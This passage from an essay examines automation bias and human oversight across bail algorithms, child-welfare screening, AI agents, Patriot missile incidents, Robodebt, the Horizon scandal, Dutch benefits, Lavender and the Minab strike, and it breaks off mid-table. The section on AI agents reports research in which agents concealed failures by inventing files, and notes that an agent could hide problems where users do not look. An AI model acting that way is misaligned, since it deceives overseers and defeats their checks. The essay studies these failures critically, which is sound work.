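Part of this low compliance came from how judges treat young defendants rather than from algorithm aversion. The tool gave young people higher scores because they reoffend more often, but judges have long been more lenient toward them because they consider them less blameworthy. After the tool was introduced, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation in which judges followed every recommendation, it rose by 15 points.

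Anyone who assessed judges only on how well they predict crime would count their leniency toward young defendants as error. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier studies did this and so exaggerated how badly judges predict. But age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so judges who disregard it will release some people who offend again.

Other departures are harder to defend. Racial disparities in sentencing grew in the courts where the scores had the most influence. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more often lenient to White defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no such increase statewide, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

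### Bail in Kentucky

A recommendation can change decisions even when it contains no new information. Kentucky's bail judges already had access to a prediction of each defendant's risk. In June 2011 the state began recommending no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, without changing how it calculated risk. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared these cases with high-risk ones, which carried no such recommendation. Decisions without money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, a relative increase of about half. The median judge still overruled the recommendation about two thirds of the time, according to Stevenson and Doleac's earlier brief.

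Some judges may have ignored the predictions until the new law required them to look, so the predictions may have caused part of the rise. Albright estimates that judges had consulted them in about 81% of cases before then. A 2025 version of Albright's paper accounts for this and still attributes a rise of 30% to 40% to the recommendation alone for cases near the cut-off.

The most revealing cases were minor charges against people with no risk factors. Judges hardly needed an algorithm to see that these defendants were low-risk, yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%. Albright attributes the rise to the protection the recommendation gave judges. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with the legislature that wrote it. The Virginia judges whom Stevenson and Doleac interviewed likewise said that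 releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. Nobody observed the Kentucky judges' motives directly, but the pattern fits people who accept advice because it is safer for them, whatever they think of its accuracy.

The recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail decisions by 17.5 points for White defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the change in June 2011, Black and White defendants with low or moderate scores had received lenient bail at similar rates.

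Albright found that most of the racial gap arose because courts with more Black defendants changed their habits less in response to the recommendation. Kentucky's judges work in particular counties, and in more than half of the counties fewer than 5% of defendants are Black. When Albright allowed for each judge's own response, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Stevenson gave another explanation to The Intercept (2020), saying that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for White defendants and higher risk for Black ones. Given Albright's result, retraining individual judges to treat the races alike would have closed little of the gap.

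### Judges against the algorithm

Neither the Virginia nor the Kentucky research shows whether a typical override improved the decision. Angelova and colleagues studied this question using 37,855 bail cases from one city between 2016 and 2020. Judges there overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

A strict judge usually has less misconduct among the people released because there are fewer of them and they are the safest. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

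To fill in the missing outcomes, they relied on the court's rotation of judges through its shifts, which meant that judges on comparable shifts saw similar defendants. For each score cut-off, they plotted misconduct against the share of low-scoring defendants that different judges released. They then extended the line to the point where a judge would release all of them, to estimate what would have happened if the court had followed the algorithm.

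On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rates. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

Better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked much the same on paper, so counting overrides would not have distinguished them. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, drug problems and money, while the worse judges attached far more to demographic facts such as race. The worse judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants, with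 no detectable reduction in misconduct. Such arbitrary inconsistency lets a formula beat an expert, whereas the better judges were finding relevant facts missing from the algorithm, as in Meehl's broken-leg example.

A court could not easily act on this by letting only its best judges override, because the estimates were generally too imprecise to show how well any particular judge did. The two groups had similar years of experience and political affiliations. The one notable difference was that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

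### Randomised trials of a risk score

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave a more favourable picture of human judgement. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score that draws on a defendant's age and criminal record and that dozens of American jurisdictions use. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that a court employee numbered cases as they arrived, which made it essentially random whether the judge saw the score. The trial covered one judge's hearings over 30 months, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024).

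Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, worked out how to compare decisions with and without the score despite the missing outcomes. They count two kinds of error, which are setting cash bail for someone who would have caused no trouble if released, and releasing someone who then does. Nobody can observe the first kind. But if g people in a group would have caused no trouble, the unnecessary bail decisions must be g minus the number of those people whom the judge released. So

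errors = g − (released, no trouble) + (released, trouble)

Here g is the number of people out of 100 who would cause no trouble if released. Random assignment makes g about the same in both groups, so it cancels when the researchers subtract one group's errors from the other's. Suppose that without the score, the judge releases 56 people who cause no trouble and 14 who do. The judge has then wrongly detained g − 56 people and wrongly released 14, which makes g − 42 errors. If the judge releases 60 and 14 with the score, there are g − 46 errors, so the score has prevented four.

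In the real trial, the score did not significantly change the error rate. The judge disagreed with its recommendations in just over 30% of cases, and showing them to the judge raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. Following the score every time would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, because it would have set cash bail for more people who would have committed no crime if released. Replacing the judge with a large language model would also have been worse.

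This result need not contradict the finding that 90% of judges do worse than an algorithm, because the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed and tested how well judges and the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as issued, including a threshold that was harsher than the judge's. A tool can rank people well and still recommend bail for too many of them. The Wisconsin judge also sometimes heard from a defence lawyer about the defendant's job and family, whereas judges in the mid-Atlantic city generally decided before the hearing. The Wisconsin judge may also be among the better 10%.

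*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the same score in Utah, where judges had the opposite inclination. The trial covered 9,855 cases in four counties, and judges decided from written files without a hearing. Judges set cash bail when the tool recommended release in 52.7% of all cases decided without the score and 46.1% of all cases decided with it. Among only the cases in which the tool recommended release, the figures are about 80% and 72%. Seeing the score made judges more lenient, but they still rejected most of its recommendations for release.

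Imai and colleagues warn that raw rearrest rates after these overrides cannot show how often judges decided correctly, because nobody saw how the defendants given cash bail would have behaved without it. When the tool recommended release and judges had not seen its score, police later rearrested 14.0% of defendants given cash bail and 9.8% of those released. The judges may have spotted extra risk that the tool missed, or some defendants may have lost their jobs while in jail and become more likely to offend.

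### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-protection hotline a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children. Call screeners decide whether to send someone to investigate. For the highest-risk cases, the tool displays a "mandatory" label, and screeners need a supervisor's approval to close such a case. The county later discovered that a software fault had been feeding the tool wrong inputs, often zeros, so screeners had seen some wrong scores.

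*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the screeners had seen and the decisions they had made. The data cover 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced. No researcher could ethically have introduced these errors into the scores for real reports of child abuse, so the fault provided a rare test of how real reviewers respond to wrong advice.

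| What the screener saw | What the tool should have shown | Share of calls investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory label | All such cases | 66% |
| Mandatory label | No mandatory label | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | A higher score | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | The same or a lower score | About 30% |

The screeners did particularly well when the score was too low. They investigated cases that should have had the mandatory label about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the fault had lowered it by more than 12 points, so the fault caused few omission errors. They were worse at resisting scores that were too high. More than half of the wrongly labelled cases still led to an investigation, and outside the top range of scores there was no clear sign that screeners noticed overestimates.

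A recalculated score is a better prediction, but it can still be wrong about a family. The visits that followed provide only a partial check, because nobody visited the families whose calls the screeners had closed. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose score had been too low, but to only 15% of the others. So the screeners seem to have recognised families with real problems.

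They also took the tool into account. After it was introduced, they still investigated about 45% of calls but chose more of the high-risk ones. The share of investigations that led to an offer of services rose from 18% to 21%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest some reasons for this success. The screeners had heard the call themselves and could still open the county's records, which held the correct information. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret the records without it. Access to correct information is not enough by itself, since Skitka's students had accurate gauges in front of them and often did not look at them. It is unclear whether screeners who had always worked with the score would have noticed as much.

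Discretion also seems to have helped with racial fairness here. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, analysed four years of decisions by call screeners and interviewed them. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which the county investigated calls about Black and White children. The workers reduced the gap to 9%, partly by considering the whole family situation and allowing for the tool's known limits. This does not prove that each decision was more accurate. Because discretion narrowed the racial gap here but widened it in Kentucky, an organisation has to measure the effect in its own records.

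### Skill and attention after long use

If the Allegheny screeners caught errors because of skills they had acquired earlier, it matters whether such skills last. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to point out suspicious growths. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

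That is a large drop for such a short time, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, and the patients or workload may have changed between the two periods. The drop also doesn't show whether the doctors had lost a skill or had just become less attentive because they were used to the AI's help. The difference matters because inattentive doctors might recover within days of losing the AI, while doctors who had lost a skill would need retraining.

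Workers' own accounts also suggest that checking declines as trust grows. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of its use. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in themselves reported more. However, respondents cannot report errors they did not notice. Self-reports are more useful when researchers can compare them with records, as Angelova and colleagues did when they asked judges what they considered and found that the answers fitted the judges' decisions.

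### Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running programs and sending messages, and asks its user to approve some of them. The user therefore has to review the agent's work, which often proceeds faster than anyone can read. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the design of current agents weakens the abilities users need to review this work.

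1. An agent produces long plans, records of its reasoning and intermediate results, more than a user can follow while also pursuing their own goal.
2. It repeatedly interrupts the user for permission. Most requests are routine, so the user starts approving them without much attention, which developers call approval fatigue.
3. The user does less of the underlying work and loses track of what the agent has done. Over time the user also loses the skill needed to judge it, and a beginner may never acquire that skill.
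4. Developers may treat approvals as a sign of success when they evaluate or retrain the agent. Training then favours whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim.
5. The next version is harder to check, and the user's attention declines further.

The first three steps extend Bainbridge's argument about process plants to office work, and some direct evidence supports them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and others on experienced programmers who supervise coding agents. The programmers took shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, or assuming that code was correct because it had passed its tests. Some felt distant from the code they had to review and found even simple faults hard to locate. Other evidence in the paper is less relevant. For instance, one study found weaker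 brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but it did not involve anyone supervising an agent.

The last two steps are a warning. Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential" and do not measure it in any product. Developers could create it by rewarding approval when they want well-checked work, even if they do not want inattentive users. Mitchell and colleagues connect the loop with findings that people prefer and trust overly agreeable language models. They also cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by inventing files, and note that an agent that can predict what its user will not inspect could hide problems there.

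An approval rate is even harder to interpret for an agent than for a bail algorithm. It covers only the steps for which the agent asked permission, so it excludes harmful steps that needed no approval. Outcomes may also take a long time to appear, so a user who approves a database change might discover the damage weeks later and never connect it with the approval. If a user approves 98 of 100 requests, the agent may be excellent, the requests may be trivial, or the user may have stopped reading them.

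Critics can reply that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They also doubt that users can adapt as quickly as agents change. The Allegheny screeners give the critics some support, since the screeners kept using their own judgement for more than a year after the tool was introduced. But they handled one call at a time and had records they could check, conditions that Mitchell and colleagues say agents' users lack.

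A more serious objection is that better agents will need less supervision, since an agent that rarely makes mistakes may do less harm even if its user has stopped checking. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown agents will become reliable enough to make oversight unnecessary, and that the remaining failures may be the rare and unfamiliar ones for which a person most needs skill. Whether such agents would do less harm depends on how quickly mistakes become rarer and how much worse the remaining ones are, but the paper doesn't estimate either.

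Employers could get better evidence than approval rates from their own systems. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as often, or spend no longer on complicated requests than on simple ones. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the user catches, which provides the right answers missing from ordinary records. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, that managers could use the results to rate employees, and that people may learn to score well without reviewing any better.

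## Case reports and official inquiries

Records cover thousands of decisions but rarely show why a reviewer accepted a particular one. Investigators can question the people involved, read their training manuals and find out how long they had to decide. A good case report can show how deadlines, targets and penalties determine what reviewers can do, but not how common a failure is, because governments hold inquiries only when decisions go wrong.

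### The Patriot misfirings of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and fires interceptor missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew.

On 22 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's radar display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that attacks radars, coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew followed the rules for self-defence, and their training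 had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The British board of inquiry listed several contributory factors, most of them outside the Patriot crew's control. Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its aircrew did not know about. The Patriot battery lacked the codes for a second kind of query, and its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of surrounding air traffic. If the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

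Commanders then told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by the engineering psychologist who led the US Army's study of the human side of both incidents, describes how this safeguard failed. Radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. A tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile and destroyed a US Navy F-18 instead.

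In an earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) diagnosed automation bias, defined broadly as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. Neither incident fits well under the narrower definition, which requires available evidence against the system. The Tornado's failure to reply agreed with the symbol on the screen, and the equipment that might have contradicted it was missing. Jovchevski and colleagues nevertheless cite both incidents as automation bias because operators had noticed that some displays were wrong. That would have been a reason for general caution, but the British summary mentions no sign on the crew's screen that this track was friendly. In the F-18 incident, the tactical director either did not know or had forgotten what the order would do in automatic mode, and never accepted a recommendation to fire.

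Overtrust is easier to find in the army as an organisation than in the crews. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but Hawley found that operators' training did not include this. The army had also grown complacent after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, and it put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley warned against blaming operators too much for doing what the army had trained them to do. The general who asked for the study described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", which is close to what Fitts had warned about in 1951.

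Two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units (18%) hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the same 30 days, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly flight in 20,500. The two rates differ so much because there were only nine enemy ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each one. When real targets are that rare, even a tiny chance of misclassifying a friendly aircraft makes mistakes a large share of all firings. Patriot's automatic mode came from a system designed for nuclear war, in which speed mattered more than avoiding the occasional mistake.

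Trusting the system also had benefits. Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. After the second misfiring, the US Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific permission. Hawley observes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission, so this decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the extra review would have done.

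### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments, often had no human reviewer. Its software, which did not use machine learning, compared the yearly income in a person's tax records with the fortnightly income they had declared while receiving benefits. If the two did not match and the person supplied no further evidence, the software spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

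Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the second half while correctly declaring no income. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight.

1. The person earned 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000 during the year.
2. Averaging turns this into A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those with no work.
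3. At that income, the benefit should have been 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$450 lower each fortnight.
4. Over 13 fortnights on benefits, the software calculates a debt of A$5,850.

Robodebt's income averaging was accurate for people who earned the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have irregular work, and for them it could show a debt when they owed nothing. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert who reported to the official inquiry adds that students were especially exposed because Australia's academic and tax years do not coincide.

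The recipient had to disprove the debt. According to Crikey, people who could not explain the difference, or who did not contact the department, received a debt, and commercial collectors pursued them. Crikey also reports that the system was sending 20,000 debt notices a week from September 2016. If an official had spent one hour checking each notice, the department would have needed more than 500 full-time reviewers. The department could send notices at that rate only because it left the checking to the recipients, some of whom no longer had payslips from years earlier.

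Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in a passage that Albanese quotes in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

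Automation bias explains little of Robodebt. Officials in the social services department had received internal legal advice in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunal members repeatedly rejected debts based on it. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, reports that public criticism was already heavy by the end of 2016, but the government continued the scheme for almost three more years. Ministers had also counted on it to save money. Some officials may sincerely have trusted the calculation, but inattention cannot explain why the scheme continued for three years while tribunals kept pointing out the error.

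Several of the 57 recommendations in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) concern how people inside government can disagree. They include consulting frontline staff when designing programmes, making managers respond to their feedback, and bringing important tribunal rulings to the attention of senior officials. Frontline staff would have known that people's hours vary from week to week, but that knowledge helps only if someone with the power to stop the scheme has to listen to them.

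### The Post Office's Horizon system

In the United Kingdom, subpostmasters run local branches of the Post Office, mostly as self-employed contractors. From 1999 the Post Office gave them Horizon, accounting software from Fujitsu. It recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have, but like Robodebt, it was not a learning system. Faults in the software could make a branch appear to be thousands of pounds short when no money was missing.

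The Post Office told subpostmasters to make up such shortfalls with their own money. A High Court judge found in 2019 that Horizon gave them no way to dispute a shortfall on screen. To continue trading, they had to accept the figure and then dispute it by telephone. They could see their own transactions but not Fujitsu's records of known faults. If a case went to court, English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

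About 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongly prosecuted, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) describes harm ranging from liability for small sums to wrongful imprisonment. *No ordinary scandal* (2025) reports that more than 10,000 people were affected, that at least 13 may have ended their lives, and that another 59 told the inquiry they had considered suicide.

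The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, was satisfied that senior and some less senior Post Office employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"* reports that they were very reluctant to admit this when they gave evidence. Some people at Fujitsu had known before the launch that Horizon could make errors. Williams found that the Post Office in practice "maintained the fiction" that Horizon's data was accurate.

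Williams's phrase covers two groups of employees. Those who should have known, but never looked into the complaints, could have had weak automation bias. Those who did know were defending figures they had reason to doubt, so they were not deferring to the computer. A jury could also have trusted the computer over the defendant, but the legal presumption already favored the computer, so a juror with no particular faith in computers might have convicted as well.

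The Horizon case is an extreme example of software being treated as the objective guide and people as its executors. When a subpostmaster's cash count differed from the software's figure, the Post Office treated the difference as human error or theft. In the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, its current chair, Nigel Railton, accepts that the organisation did not listen to subpostmasters. Hundreds of similar complaints from unconnected branches would have been good evidence of a software fault if someone had considered them together, but a single subpostmaster on the telephone could not do that.

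### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a learning system to score applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to contain mistakes or fraud, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the system treated lacking Dutch citizenship as a sign of higher risk and that the officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. They therefore had no way to judge whether a high score was justified.

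This arrangement can discriminate even if the officials judge every application perfectly. Suppose there are 10,000 applications from Dutch citizens and 10,000 from foreign citizens, and 5% of each contain a mistake. If the model sends officials 200 of the Dutch applications and 2,000 of the foreign ones because of nationality, and otherwise picks no better than chance, they will find 10 mistakes by Dutch applicants and 100 by foreign ones. All 110 findings are right, so no official has made a commission error, yet foreign citizens who made a mistake are ten times as likely to be caught. Removing automation bias would therefore not remove the disparity.

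Much of the harm came from the penalties. The authority read the law strictly, and the highest administrative court upheld that reading until 2019. Parents who could not document a small part of their own childcare payments could lose the allowance for the whole year. A parent who had received €12,000 in allowances and could not document a few hundred euros in payments could have to repay all €12,000. Tens of thousands of parents got into difficulty, many of them from immigrant families. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority ruled that the use of nationality in the risk model was unlawful and discriminatory. The same year, a parliamentary committee concluded that the government, parliament and courts had all failed these parents. The government resigned in January 2021.

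Officials used the risk model to choose some families for investigation but selected others in different ways, including whole groups who had used the same childcare agency, so not every ruined family can be attributed to an algorithm. A lighter penalty would have made the model's bias much less harmful. A fairer model would have spread the penalty more evenly, but the penalty would still have been harsh.

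### Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* described an Israeli system that marked suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as possible bombing targets. The article relies on anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, and no public inquiry has tested their accounts. They said the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians and the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war in Gaza. In an extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one officer describes spending about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm that the person was male. The officers also said they did not have to examine the underlying intelligence or why the system had marked someone.

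The reported error rate was 10% (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). If that rate held for all 37,000 people, the system would have marked 3,700 of them wrongly. Checking that a target is male would not catch any man the system had marked by mistake.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It said in a statement, quoted in The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that in both accounts the software first gathered and sorted information; the accounts differ on what people did next.

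Some scholars have called Lavender a case of automation bias, but Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if a reviewer has a few seconds per target and no time to verify anything, the resulting deaths are due to "wrongful use or malicious misuse" of the system. The distinction affects what an organisation should change, because training reviewers to be more sceptical would do little if they still had only 20 seconds per target.

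The right diagnosis depends on whose account is true. If commanders approved the 20-second check, as the officers said, Jovchevski and colleagues' argument applies. If the rules required an independent examination and allowed time for it, an analyst who stopped after 20 seconds showed weak automation bias. The word "personally" in the officer's account leaves some room for this second reading, since the officer may have chosen to spend so little time. An analyst could also have been officially allowed enough time but faced pressure to keep up with the queue.

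The lack of time was partly a choice, because commanders decide how many analysts to assign and how many targets to approve per day. Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and 18,500 hours at half an hour each. A hundred analysts working 40 hours a week could finish the longer review in less than five weeks, though real checks might take much longer than half an hour and an army at war may not want to wait.

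More time may not be enough either, since Shaw and Nave found that a time limit hardly changed how often people followed wrong answers. Reviewers need time to do the job, but they may not do it even when they have plenty. An inquiry therefore has to establish what the reviewer could have checked before it blames the schedule or the person.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles struck an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. O'Connor (2026) reports 156 civilian deaths, 120 of them children, in the November Newsweek analysis *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Other counts differ somewhat. O'Connor writes that the Pentagon has still not released its findings, and that media reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

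The most detailed account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. It draws on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. Most later articles repeat this account, so they do not independently confirm it. The investigation describes the following sequence of events.

1. US intelligence had classified the site years earlier as part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls and play markings.
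2. An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system with no connection to the main database for targeting.
3. Staff entered the site, still classified as military, into the Maven Smart System, software from the company Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data for commanders. The site came out as a recommended target for the first day.
4. The US administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which shortened the time for finalising targets. Preparing target lists had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, and Maven reduced much of this work to minutes.
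5. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why.
6. No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. Cuts had reduced the responsible team at US Central Command from ten people to one, and planners had not involved it.

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that former military officials blamed people, not AI, because people had maintained the outdated data. Neither statement rules out over-reliance, since users can expect software to do something it was not designed to do, even when it works correctly. According to a person familiar with the matter, Palantir added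 a function after the strike that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. If so, Maven lacked this function when the staff who relied on it for such checks were using it before the strike.

This case comes closest of all to an omission error, if staff took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the intelligence was sound. Contrary evidence existed, since the school operated openly and, according to Military Times, had its own website. But the published accounts do not establish how long anyone spent reviewing the target, which images that person could see, or whether anyone but the 2019 analyst had doubts. Without those facts, "over-reliance on AI" could describe a careless reviewer, a reviewer who had only two minutes, or a planning process in which each person assumed that someone else had checked.

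The reporting also does not show that AI chose the school by itself. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* makes this point and cites Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, who said that people keep the final authority over what to attack. People had that authority in Minab too, but they did not have the 2019 analyst's correct observation, which had been in a government computer for more than six years.

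Speed may also have made an old kind of mistake more frequent. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up such errors if it only copies existing tasks. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If outdated records affect the same share of targets as before, an army that strikes ten times as many targets will make ten times as many of these mistakes, even if its reviewers are just as careful with each one.

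### The moral crumple zone

After such a failure, people often blame whoever was closest to the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Whether by accident or by design, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and of those who built and managed it.

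Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the equipment was good enough that the incident would have been minor if not for human failures. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged filters that set off the accident.

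Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but argues that people judge those mistakes as if the operators had the information and control that designers and managers denied them. The US Army's treatment of the F-18 incident fits this description. An army board recommended an official reprimand for the tactical director for not stopping the interceptor after launch. Hawley, who had set out most of the dangers in a 1992 paper, considered the recommendation unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias, since the army had chosen the automatic mode, shortened the training and ignored warnings for years.

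But the nearest human is not always blamed. The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that US Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and that nobody faced charges or discipline. In Robodebt and Horizon, the people blamed had even less control than Elish's operators. Welfare recipients did not operate the debt software at all, and subpostmasters who used Horizon correctly could still go to prison for its faults.

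Having limited control does not remove all responsibility. An analyst who approves a bombing after 20 seconds could have refused, though perhaps with serious personal consequences. Blaming "the system" can also protect the people who set the deadline or cut the staff, because it does not identify them. In the Minab case, neither "AI was to blame" nor "humans were to blame" identifies them. United Nations investigators were more specific about who had the duty to check. According to the Los Angeles Times, they concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

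## Trials of remedies and the legal duty of human oversight

Any measure that makes people reject more advice will reduce over-reliance, so a trial of a remedy also has to measure how often people accept correct advice. Suppose a recruiter accepts 90% of an AI's correct recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones. After a training course, the recruiter accepts 70% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Over-reliance has fallen by a third, but the recruiter is no better at telling good advice from bad, since the gap between the two rates is still 30 percentage points. If 90% of the AI's recommendations are correct, the share that the recruiter rightly accepts or rejects falls from 85% to 69%.

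### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing comes from fields such as medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt a hasty judgement. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a similar-tasting replacement with less. Some worked alone, some saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and others used one of three forcing designs. These made them answer before seeing the suggestion and then revise, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

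| Picked the right ingredient to remove | Alone | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
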